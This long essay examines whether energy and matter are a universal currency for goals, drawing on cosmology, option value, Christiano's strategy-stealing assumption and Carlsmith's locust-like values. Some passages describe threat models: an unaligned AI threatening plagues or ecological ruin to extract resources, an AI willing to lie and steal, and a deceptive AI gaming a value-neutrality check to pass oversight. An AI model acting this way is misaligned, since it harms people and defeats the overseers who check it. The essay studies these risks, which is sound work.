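People may reach even a narrow target if they aim for it. Forethought notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers try to build them. People who want different things can also trade. One group might turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and leave every other galaxy to a group that wants as much happiness as possible. A group that values bliss and one that values wisdom might create beings with both. But two groups that each want everyone to worship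 their own god have much less to offer each other. According to Forethought, MacAskill estimates that if humanity survives, the future will on average be 5% to 10% as good as it could be.

Free energy and matter can still help an agent reach a narrow target. The *E. coli* genome is an extremely narrow target, yet a cell that has the design reproduces it routinely. A society with abundant resources but no reliable way to recognise a good future is more like the agent searching for the burnt poem, because neither can reliably tell when it has found what it wants.

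### What resources can still do

Someone defending the idea of a universal currency could grant all this and reply that resources still help with particular goods. People can use them to search for a surviving copy, provide guards and fireproof storage, and make the owner an offer. If fire, theft or decay has a 1% chance of destroying a painting each year, the painting has a 37% chance of lasting a century. If better storage cuts the yearly risk to 0.01%, that chance rises to 99%.

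Bargaining is less dependable, because some owners will refuse any price. Forethought expects advanced AI to make trade easier by reducing its costs and making contracts impossible to break. But Forethought also warns that someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract resources from someone who does. Someone could hold an irreplaceable painting hostage in the same way.

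All of this supports the acceptance claim, but only while there is still something to find, protect or bargain for. No amount of resources can restore an original that has been destroyed. The owner of a burnt Vermeer can't replace it as easily as the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Bit Universe can replace a burnt bit, which it can't restore but can make up for with another 1 that counts just as much.

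The danger is greatest when gathering resources destroys the original, as it would with Elliot's dunes. An ancient forest is both a particular good and a store of fuel, but even a dense one holds perhaps only a few months' worth of the sunlight that falls on the same area. An agent that burned it would gain energy that it could have collected elsewhere by waiting a little longer. It could later plant the same species in the same places, but the new forest would still be a replacement.

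## Which goals need a particular place or date?

A monument on a particular hill can use any sound stone and energy from any source, as long as both reach the hill. If the monument has to be ready for a centenary, they must also arrive in time. For goals like this, one joule or kilogram is still as good as another, but distance and delay limit how much of the universe's supply can help.

### An agent that cares about one small region

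Bostrom argued that an agent that cares only about what happens in one small region of space, such as its home planet, would still have reasons to harvest the rest of the cosmos. It could use distant matter to build computers that find better ways of using the resources inside the region, and to build ever stronger defences around it. Because expanding with self-copying probes would need so few of its resources, Bostrom thought the agent might keep expanding indefinitely, even if each addition helped much less than the last.

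For the monument, the returns on extra resources fall very quickly. Lifting 10,000 tonnes of stone by 100 metres takes about 10 gigajoules, which a one-gigawatt power station delivers in ten seconds. Extra resources beyond that mostly help to improve the design or protect the result. Suppose the agent generates designs at random, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n designs then has an average quality of n/(n + 1). With a million designs, that is about 0.999999, so computers a billion times as powerful could raise it by less than a millionth.

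Harder planning problems leave more room for improvement, but extra computing power may not help much there either. In the trial-and-error search for a DNA sequence, each extra letter multiplied the work by four, so a galaxy of 100 billion Sun-like stars could power a search for sequences only 18 letters longer than a single star could.

The value of defences depends on what threatens the region. Without rivals, the main threats are natural, such as asteroids and the slow brightening of the Sun. The solar system's resources would be enough to deal with much of this danger, so another galaxy would add very little. Rivals make defences much more valuable, but they also make the galaxy harder to acquire, because they may want it too. Bostrom's argument is therefore most convincing for an agent that has seen no rivals but can't rule them out, and can still claim territory easily. He acknowledges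 that nobody fully understands how this kind of uncertainty changes the reasons to expand.

Far-off defences also react slowly. News of an attack on the home planet would take 1,000 years to reach an outpost 1,000 light years away. Sandberg and colleagues note that a defender can keep far more equipment at home than an attacker can transport. But the attacker's call for help reaches a larger region over time, so a long war could favour either side.

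Expansion can also create new threats. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, a study of how far a civilisation could ever reach, Ord (2021) warns that the values of scattered settlements might drift until they no longer serve the original aims. If an agent sends out self-copying probes to protect a monument on one hill, the probes' descendants might eventually threaten it. If a galaxy's worth of computers would improve the monument by less than a millionth, a one-in-a-million chance of losing it this way is enough reason not to expand.

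### What it takes to bring matter home

An agent that needs matter in one place has to use some of it as fuel to move the rest. The best possible rocket turns its fuel entirely into light and fires the light out behind it. If it has to reach a speed v, written as a fraction of the speed of light, the share of its mass that is left is

√((1 − v) / (1 + v))

This is 90% at a tenth of the speed of light, 58% at half and 23% at nine-tenths. The speed is important because matter sent home has to outrun the expansion of the universe, and more distant galaxies recede faster.

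Sandberg and colleagues added up these losses over all the matter an agent could send back. If the agent's machines were already in place everywhere, 35% of the mass would get home, and the agent would use up the rest on the way. But the galaxies recede further while the machines travel out. Even if the machines travel at the speed of light, the share falls to 7.7%, and the agent can't bring back anything from more than about 8 billion light years away.

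That 7.7% would be about 2,700 times the mass of the supercluster the agent started from. But the calculation leaves out the fuel needed to slow down on arrival, and it assumes that gas and dark matter can serve as fuel. If they can't, Sandberg and colleagues expect the yield to fall to about a hundredth of this, with further losses from moving the matter out of its own galaxy cluster's gravity. An agent that can use matter where it finds it avoids all these losses.

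Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, worked out how a civilisation could surround stars with collectors and use the captured starlight to push them towards home. With perfect efficiency, a star like the Sun would reach 1.2% of the speed of light after a billion years. The best stars to move have between 0.2 and 1 times the Sun's mass, because heavier stars burn out before they arrive and lighter ones are too dim to accelerate quickly enough.

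Hooper estimated that a civilisation travelling at up to a tenth of the speed of light could collect stars from as far as 210 million light years away. In 30 billion years it would have several thousand times as much starlight as it would if it had done nothing. Hooper does not explain how the collectors would turn light into motion so efficiently. Simple mirrors would give the star less than a hundredth of the speed.

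Loeb replied in *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* (2018) that a civilisation could instead move to a rich cluster of galaxies, where gravity has already gathered the matter. This is a much better plan for an agent that wants energy and doesn't mind where it lives. An agent that cares about a particular hill on Earth can't follow it, unless it also moves the Earth and is satisfied with the hill in its new location.

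### When other galaxies become unreachable

Matter that an agent leaves behind will eventually be out of reach. The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, a few dozen galaxies that gravity holds together. In *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure*, Nagamine and Loeb simulated the future of the surrounding region and found that gravity is too weak to hold the Local Group and the nearby Virgo cluster together. In about 88 billion years, Virgo will be so far away that nothing sent from here could ever reach it. Ord estimates that the Local Group will be isolated in 150 billion years, and other estimates fall between these two or slightly later.

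The losses build up slowly. Ord calculates that about three of the 20 billion galaxies now within reach move out of reach each year, and that it would take 50 million years to lose 1%. Once the Local Group is isolated, only its own 55 galaxies will be left. Travelling fast matters more than starting early, because craft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light can reach only a thousandth as much matter as light can.

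All these figures assume that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Recent surveys have cast doubt on this. Physics World's *DESI delivers a cosmological bombshell* reports signs that dark energy is weakening, based on a survey combined with observations of supernovae and the cosmic background radiation. The evidence reached 4.2 standard deviations, short of the 5 that cosmologists require for a discovery. The final results of a separate 20-year survey also don't quite fit the standard model of cosmology, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026).

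Even if dark energy is weakening, it could still be strong enough to accelerate the expansion of the universe, and *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) reports that it is. If the acceleration eventually stopped, groups of galaxies might never become isolated, and an agent could keep collecting matter for far longer. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) also mentions a remote possibility that the expansion will reverse and the universe will collapse, which would give every goal a deadline.

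### Goals that need contact

If the standard model is right, isolation affects some goals much more than others. Sandberg and colleagues compare a civilisation that values happiness or beauty wherever it occurs with one that values knowledge shared by all its members. For the first, what it achieves in every galaxy counts towards the total, even if the galaxies permanently lose contact with one another. The second gains little from settling beyond the largest region that will stay connected.

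Suppose each galaxy adds one unit of value. The first civilisation could eventually achieve 20 billion units. The second could keep only 55 if it stayed in the Local Group, or about 1,000 if it moved to the Virgo cluster, plus whatever it could bring in from outside. Both civilisations start with the same resources, but their outcomes differ by a factor of at least 20 million.

Goals that need only temporary contact fall in between. A craft travelling at nearly the speed of light could visit any of about 2 billion galaxies and come back. An agent that wanted a single report from each galaxy it used could therefore use about a tenth of the galaxies it can reach. Ord says that hundreds of messages could pass between neighbouring groups of galaxies before contact becomes impossible.

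An agent can make delays more bearable by running minds slowly. To a mind running at a millionth of normal speed, a message that takes a year seems to take 32 seconds. Slower running also tends to waste less energy, so minds in contact can spread over much more space if they have plenty of time. But slowing down doesn't help once the galaxies are isolated, because messages between them will never arrive.

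Sandberg and colleagues point out that anyone moving galaxies together to keep them connected would be very conspicuous. Astronomers have seen no sign of this, so probably nobody in the surveyed universe is trying to gather as much connected matter as possible. We can infer little from this about how common such goals are among possible agents, because there may be nobody out there with any goals.

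### What a deadline changes

No amount of energy can help an agent meet a date that has already passed. If the date is still ahead, only the energy the agent can use before then matters. A battery might store 1,000 kilowatt-hours but deliver no more than 10 kilowatts, so someone with an hour to finish a job can use only 10 kilowatt-hours of it. Adding a second identical battery would double that amount, but giving the first one ten times the storage would not increase it. In ten years, the Sun gives off only about a billionth of the energy it will release in its lifetime.

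Distance also limits what an agent can use. Suppose an agent has ten years to finish a job on Earth and sends a craft to fetch something for it. Even at the speed of light, the craft couldn't return in time from more than five light years away. Besides the Sun, only the three stars of Alpha Centauri are that close, out of at least 100 billion in the galaxy. A round trip there would leave at most about a year and a half to load the craft and use what it brings back. At half the speed of light, the craft couldn't get to another star and back in time.

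Going faster also takes much more energy. A kilogram of hydrogen travelling at 1% of the speed of light has 4.5 × 10¹² joules of kinetic energy, less than 1% of what it would release by fusing into helium. At a tenth of the speed of light it has a hundred times as much, or about 70% of the fusion energy. An agent in a hurry could use most of a fuel's energy to deliver it.

Building more machines on the spot is often a better option, but that takes time too. If factories copy themselves once a year, starting with two instead of one saves exactly one year. If the deadline is only a month away, doubling every year is almost useless, and the agent has to rely on the machines it already has.

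Computing is also less efficient when it is rushed. In *Finite-time Landauer principle* (2020), as in the cantilever experiment, the energy needed beyond Landauer's limit is inversely proportional to the time allowed. If erasing a bit in one second takes 5% more energy than the limit, erasing it in a hundredth of a second takes six times the limit.

A date in the distant future requires different resources. An agent that wants a record to be readable in a million years needs durable materials, spare copies and a small, steady supply of energy for repairs. Sandberg and colleagues cite a result that a system can have some chance of lasting forever if it keeps adding backups, even very slowly. In practice, physical processes such as the possible decay of protons would eventually limit how long it could last.

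### Jobs that have to happen in order

A large computer can help an agent meet a deadline if the job can be divided into parts that run at the same time. Suppose a machine has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a proof within an hour, and other machines can try different approaches independently. A thousand machines then have a 63% chance of success, and ten thousand have a 99.995% chance. But if each step depends on the one before, and even the shortest route to the proof takes two hours on the fastest machine, adding machines of the same speed won't produce the proof within an hour.

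*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that many useful problems are of this second kind, including simulating the motion of many interacting bodies, making a sequence of decisions and answering mathematical questions. The hypothesis concerns the hardest cases of each problem. The paper allows that parallel methods may solve most cases that come up in practice, or give good enough approximate answers.

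A spread-out machine can even be worse than a compact one for serial work, because signals take longer to cross it. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a blog post about planet-sized computers, gives a signal crossing time of 0.04 seconds for a machine the size of the Earth. If every step needs results from the far side, the machine can complete only 25 steps a second, or 90,000 an hour. For a machine ten centimetres across, the same limit is about 10¹³ steps an hour.

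However, heat makes it difficult to pack a lot of computing power into a small space. The same post considers a ball of processors that produces 100 watts per cubic centimetre, about as much as today's chips, and cools only by radiating from its surface. If its radius were more than 29 centimetres, it would get hotter than 3,600 kelvin and melt. Pumping coolant through the ball allows it to be larger, but the pipes push the processors further apart.

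A larger machine run slowly is often better for parallel work. The post describes a design that could have a radius of 470 metres at full speed. Running each part at 3% of that speed cuts its heat output to a thousandth, so the radius can grow to 470 kilometres. The larger machine performs about 30 million times as many operations a second, although any chain of dependent steps takes at least 30 times as long. An agent with a parallel job can therefore use a small planet's worth of matter, while an agent with a serial job may do best with a single excellent chip.

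### How much extra time is worth

Even for parallel work, extra time increases the total amount of computation surprisingly slowly. The civilisation that cut its power to a sixteenth, for example, erased only twice as many bits in sixteen times as long. Sandberg and colleagues' general rule, for a civilisation that uses a store of energy E steadily over a time t, follows in three steps:

1. Its power is E/t. The power that a warm body radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature, so the civilisation's temperature is proportional to (E/t)^¼.
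2. By Landauer's limit, the energy needed for each erasure is proportional to the temperature.
3. The total number of erasures is the energy store divided by the energy per erasure, so it is proportional to E^¾ × t^¼.

With the same energy and radiator, an agent needs 10,000 times as long to erase ten times as many bits. Doubling its energy store multiplies the number of bits it can erase by 1.7. Doubling its radius multiplies that number by 1.4, because a body with a larger surface stays cooler at the same power. An agent can therefore make up for a tight deadline with more energy or a larger radiator, but how much more it needs depends on how much time, energy and radiator area it already has.

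Sandberg and colleagues compare two civilisations that use up the ordinary matter of a supercluster. One has to finish within 10³³ years, before its protons decay, and runs at about eight millionths of a kelvin. The other runs at a hundred-millionth of a kelvin and takes nearly 600 billion times as long, but erases only about 760 times as many bits with the same energy.

The formula stops working once the civilisation is nearly as cold as the sky, because extra time then brings no more cooling unless the sky gets colder. It also assumes that the heat goes into the sky. An agent with its own cold reservoir needs extra time mainly to reduce friction.

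### Four agents and one distant star

The four agents below all want free energy and matter, but each can use a different part of the supply. The last column shows what each would gain from an unclaimed star 1,000 light years away. The agent with an hour to find a proof can only use computers within 30 light minutes, which rules out even Jupiter, because the question has to reach the computer and the answer has to come back within the hour.

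| The agent's goal | Resources it can use | What the star adds |
|---|---|---|
| The most computation ever | Energy and matter from up to 20 billion galaxies, used where they are and as slowly as efficiency requires | Another star's worth of computation |
| A proof within the hour | Computers already running within 30 light minutes, with power available now; for serial steps, one small, fast machine | Nothing |
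| A monument on one hill | Stone and energy that can reach the hill, plus computers and defences elsewhere that help less and less | At best a slightly better design or a safer hill, with any new design arriving after at least 2,000 years |
| Minds that stay in contact | Matter in one group or cluster of galaxies, plus whatever the agent can haul there | More minds, if they can wait 2,000 years for a reply |

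## Does gathering generic resources keep options open for people who have not decided what they want?

Someone building a monument on a particular hill can work out which resources will help, but an AI working for people who haven't decided what they want can't. It could instead collect energy and matter, keep them safe and let people choose later. If free energy and matter were a universal currency, people would lose nothing by this.

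Paul Christiano relied on a version of this plan in a 2019 essay about competition between people and AI. An unaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want, might have a simple goal such as making paperclips and could start work at once, while people need time to think. Christiano asked whether people would lose their share of the future by taking that time.

### Copying a strategy but not its goal

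Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and people whose AI does what they want control the other 99%. These people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as that AI, people should end up with 99% of the influence.

Christiano calls the condition in that last sentence the strategy-stealing assumption. The full assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similar-sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. The name comes from a proof about symmetrical games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a guaranteed win in such a game, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same winning strategy. Christiano's aligned AI uses a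 method of finding plans as good as its rival's, so it doesn't have to spy on the rival, just as the first player doesn't have to watch an opponent and imitate its moves.

A paperclip-making AI might mine asteroids, build power stations, and turn its metal into paperclips only at the end. An AI working for people could take all the same steps except the last. In Christiano's simplest example, both AIs make money in the same way but pay it into different bank accounts.

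The argument that gathering resources keeps people's options open depends on two assumptions. The resources a plan produces along the way must be useful for other goals, as metal and power stations are, and people must later be able to turn them into whatever they have chosen. Even if people's AI performs exactly as well as its rival, they only get a stock of resources as large as the rival's, which they may not be able to turn into what they want.

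The plan may also destroy things that people would later find they value. One reader of the essay described an unaligned AI that destroys things people might value to get resources useful to itself, while people's AI copies it before they have worked out what they value. The reader then dropped the objection because Christiano intended the arrangement to be temporary. People would settle what they value before they used most of the universe's resources, perhaps within 1,000 years. This is a good answer for distant galaxies, but it is weak for things on Earth because an AI could use those up in the first few decades.

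Christiano's safeguard is that the AI should gather resources without causing harm that its users would consider serious after reflection. Their view after reflection may differ from what they think now, so the AI has to predict a judgement they haven't made yet to determine whether it may clear a forest.

### Why people are harder to gather for

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that nobody works out how to align AI. Several others arise because people care about more than how many resources they have.

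People have to survive to decide what they want, and they are fragile. A paperclip-making AI could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on, and paperclips have no equivalent weakness. Christiano notes that machines might instead be at a disadvantage, since they depend on complicated infrastructure. As a last resort, an AI working for people could put them in storage and revive them later, though he thinks this will almost certainly be unnecessary.

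People may also care what others do with their own shares. Someone who objects to cruelty won't be satisfied with controlling a galaxy if the next one is full of cruelty. Bargaining over such preferences can favour a minority. In Christiano's example, 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority can't make the same threat if it wants the world to survive. Christiano had no firm view on how serious the problem is.

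Scruples about how to gather resources are another handicap. In a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith pointed out that a paperclip maximiser may be willing to lie, cheat and steal, and that the most competitive strategy might involve suffering or tyranny. Even a short delay can leave an AI with a much smaller share of resources. Suppose two AIs start out equal and double in size every year, but one spends the first year getting permission from the people whose land it wants to use. It will then be half the size of the other, and if both keep growing until they have claimed everything, it will end up with a third instead of half.

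People also want to spend some of their resources on living well now. If they hold 99% of resources and invest a tenth of that in the future, while the unaligned AI invests all of its 1%, the AI makes about 9% of the total investment. Christiano expects this to be a one-time advantage, which the majority could reduce, for example by taxing savers.

He concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption isn't really true, but is close enough that people can mostly act as if it were and study the exceptions. He adds that a large majority could often stop a minority from doing harm without having to outcompete it. Another reader took the same exceptions as good evidence that the assumption is mostly false.

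### Equal shares and unequal results

Suppose an AI has secured 100 star systems for people, 50 near Earth and 50 far away, each with the same amount of matter and free energy. It hands them over to two groups that have now decided what they want. The settlers want as many happy lives as possible and don't mind where, so every system is worth 1 to them. The neighbours want a society that stays in close touch with Earth, so a near system is worth 1 to them but a far one only 0.1.

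An AI that measured fairness in joules could give the neighbours the 50 far systems and the settlers the 50 near ones. The groups would then have equal shares, but the neighbours would get only 5 of the 55 units they could have had with everything, while the settlers would get 50 out of 100. Trade can change this considerably:

| Agreement | Value to the neighbours | Value to the settlers |
|---|---|---|
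| No trade | 5 | 50 |
| 50 far systems for 49 near ones | 49 | 51 |
| 50 far systems for 6 near ones | 6 | 94 |

Either trade would leave both groups better off than no trade. Which one they agree on depends on how they bargain, so their equal shares don't ensure an equal outcome even after trading.

Now suppose the AI had used up all 50 near systems to claim 100 more far ones before handing anything over. It would have 150 systems to distribute, and by its own measure it would have done 50% better. If each group received 75, the settlers would get 75 units of value and the neighbours 7.5. The groups would have nothing to trade, because all the remaining systems would be alike.

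Forethought expects groups to have plenty of reasons to trade even in a technologically mature society. They may want different locations or natural resources. Some may want goods soon, to benefit people alive now, while others are happy to wait. They may also differ in how much risk they accept, for example when nobody can tell whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

When a group wants something particular, generic resources are a poorer substitute for it, but the group has the advantage that it can trade for something others may hardly value. By contrast, Forethought thinks groups that each want to turn as much matter as possible into their own favourite thing would usually gain little from trade.

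The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* uses the example of two groups with opposing plans for the same ecosystems. Deep ecologists value natural ecosystems for their own sake, while animal welfarists might want to change them to reduce suffering. The paper recommends stronger institutions for reaching compromises, supported by moral tolerance, democracy and trade. Any compromise these two groups might reach about a forest requires the forest to still exist.

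An AI that makes everyone rich before they negotiate could also make agreement harder. Forethought notes that some people have a few wants that a modest amount of resources would satisfy, plus a weaker desire for as much as possible of something else. If they bargained today, they might get most of what they want by securing enough for the modest wants. Once they are very rich, those wants are already met, and only the unlimited desire is left to bargain over.

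Forethought concludes that if people can prevent threats to destroy things others value, trade could produce a mostly great future according to many moral views. The main exceptions are views on which value keeps rising in proportion to resources. If such threats do occur, the outlook is also poor on many of the other views, because carrying out even a few could do enormous damage. Forethought also recommends setting aside a small share of resources for views that are easy to satisfy, since this could achieve nearly everything that matters on those views while leaving most resources for the rest.

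### An AI that serves some goals better than others

People could have the right resources and still satisfy some of their values much better than others, because their AI is more skilled at some tasks than others. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2020), in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing*, imagines an AI that tries to do whatever Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asks. Pichai wants Google to make money, but he also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in a good state. If the AI is much better at making money, he may give it a lot of power for that purpose without realising that his other values will suffer. Even if he does realise, competition from companies with similar AIs could force him to do it anyway.

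Hubinger thinks current training methods favour goals that are easy to measure, such as profit. Resources could then flow to those goals even though nobody decided they mattered most.

A year earlier, *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (Hubinger, 2019) had proposed a way to check for this. It compares how much an AI's method of choosing actions would help each of a range of goals that people might have, relative to doing nothing. The method is value-neutral if it helps them all about equally, so the standard deviation of the gains measures how far it is from neutral. Gains of 30 points on each of three goals have a standard deviation of 0, while gains of 60, 20 and 10 have the same average but a standard deviation of about 22.

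A commenter pointed out that some goals, such as building perpetual motion machines, are impossible to make progress on. Including one would make even an impartial AI look biased. Hubinger's later version handles goals of unequal difficulty by measuring what fraction of possible plans, weighted towards simple ones, would do as well as the AI. If the AI matches a random choice from the best 1 in 1,024 plans for making money, it has 10 bits of optimisation power for that goal, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. If it only matches a random choice from the best 1 in 8 plans for improving the world, it has 3 bits for that goal, which shows that it favours making money.

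Another commenter worried that a deceptive AI could behave neutrally to pass the check. Hubinger replied that the check should examine the algorithm inside the AI instead of its output, but agreed that an AI with long-term plans might still be able to cheat. He describes his formula as something for others to improve.

The ranking version is also limited as a guide to gathering resources because it compares the AI's plans only with the other available plans. It therefore measures the AI's skill rather than the state of the world. After the near star systems are gone, an AI might find the best remaining plan for the neighbours as well as for the settlers. It would pass the test even though the neighbours could get at most 15 units from what is left.

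Sometimes even an impartial AI can't avoid favouring one goal. A comment on Hubinger's 2019 proposal describes a maze in which half the destinations lie behind a one-way door on the left and the other half behind one on the right. Going through either door rules out half the destinations, so an AI that doesn't know where people want to go has a reason to wait.

### What it is worth to wait

Economists have worked out how strong that reason is. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody knows how much people will value it later. Development is permanent, whereas people who preserve the land can still develop it in future. Keeping that choice has a value of its own, which economists call option value. (Some call it quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older idea based on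 people's dislike of risk.)

Suppose an AI could replace an ancient forest with a solar farm. The farm would produce energy worth 3 units in the first period and 12 in the second. By the start of the second period, people will have decided how much they value the forest. Keeping it will then be worth either 20 units to them or nothing, with equal probability. For simplicity, the forest is worth nothing in the first period.

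- If the AI builds now, the expected value is 3 + 12 = 15.
- If it waits but fixes its second-period plan in advance, it can keep the forest for an average of 10 or build the farm for 12. The better plan is worth 12.
- If it waits and lets people choose once they know, they keep the forest half the time and build the farm half the time. This is worth ½ × 20 + ½ × 12 = 16.

The option value is the difference between the last two figures, 16 − 12 = 4. In general, it is

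E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D])

where K is the later value of keeping the forest, D is the later value of developing it, and E means the average over what people might discover. It can't be negative, because choosing the better option in each case is at least as good as always choosing the same one. This is true even if people don't mind risk at all.

An AI that replaced the uncertain future with its average would compare 15 with 12 and destroy the forest. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, have used averages this way. He also shows that the same formula applies to a company deciding whether to build a factory now or wait to see how prices change. In both cases, waiting is valuable because the decision-maker will learn something and can still act on it.

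Option value can be outweighed. If the solar farm produced 5 units in the first period instead of 3, building now would be worth 17 and waiting would be worth 16. The example also assumes that people will eventually be willing to weigh the forest against energy on one scale. If an AI doesn't know whether they will, it has another reason to leave the forest alone.

The argument also depends on people being able to learn more. According to the OECD, the usual rule for comparing costs and benefits needs this adjustment only when people face uncertainty and an irreversible choice, and can learn more. If people would be just as unsure about the forest in the second period, the AI would gain nothing by waiting for them.

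Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. If people can learn only by developing some of it, they have less reason to wait. They might do better to clear one hectare in a hundred and see whether they miss what was there. Similarly, an AI could build one new kind of city before offering to rebuild the others.

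People might also each learn different things. Forethought expects that people who reflect for a long time, with help from different AI advisers, could end up disagreeing much more than they do now. Waiting could still help, because those who came to value the forest could then bargain for it.

An AI often gives up little energy by waiting. Galaxies move out of reach so slowly that 1,000 years of thought would lose only about 0.000015% of those now within reach. Meanwhile, the AI could gather resources that hardly anyone is likely to want for themselves, such as sunlight that would otherwise escape into empty space. It would need to be more careful with stars, because feeding them to black holes for energy uses up matter that people might later want for planets.

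### Competing with values that burn resources

Waiting to decide is riskier if someone else is rushing to use up resources. In his talk, Carlsmith described "locust-like" values, which favour growing and consuming resources as fast as possible for its own sake. An agent with these values might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, whereas a paperclip maximiser would want to keep the galaxy to turn it into paperclips.

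An AI working for people can't usefully copy this strategy, because if it burned its galaxies too, it would have nothing left to give people when they made up their minds. Christiano's argument works against the paperclip maximiser because both AIs aim to reach the last step with as many resources as possible, but it doesn't work against the locust-like agent, which has no last step.

A small difference in speed could matter a great deal. If two civilisations set out together from the same place and one travels 1% faster, it reaches every galaxy first. With a head start of a million years, the slower one would stay ahead for 101 million years, if we ignore the expansion of the universe.

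Carlsmith separates this problem from races that harm everyone who takes part. Several civilisations might each waste resources rushing to claim territory, though all would prefer to go slowly. They could solve this with an agreement that each can trust the others to keep, and he is optimistic that better technology will help. Locust-like agents have no reason to sign, because they want the waste, and they would also welcome an arms race.

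One reply is that burning galaxies may not bring much advantage. Spacecraft can't exceed the speed of light, and near that speed, extra fuel makes them only slightly faster. Defenders may also be able to hold what they have. A commenter on the talk put the chance that space conflict mostly favours defenders at perhaps 80%, so that doing nothing about locust-like values would lose only about 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about this. An advantage for defenders would also protect only the galaxies that people reached first, so the pressure to hurry would remain.

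Locust-like values may also be rare. Carlsmith concedes that it is slightly unfair to search through all possible values for one that beats goodness, since real competition may never produce it. But he worries that agents who value growth a little for its own sake may grow a little faster, and so gradually become more common and more extreme.

A world that such agents controlled might still have some value. They would need to be highly intelligent to build spacecraft and outwit their rivals, and if consciousness comes with that kind of intelligence, many of them might be conscious. Carlsmith treats this as an open question, but he thinks the outcome could be bad enough that people shouldn't simply leave it to competition.

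The direct solution is to stop anyone from creating locust-like agents, or to stop those agents from becoming powerful. This could mean enforcing limits on space settlement, reproduction, technology or weapons. Carlsmith calls such control "scary" because it could become tyrannical or end exploration and learning. He still concludes that the best futures would probably need a good deal of it, at least against locust-like values. People who had hoped to gather resources first and decide everything later would then have to decide early which values to forbid and whom to trust to enforce the ban.
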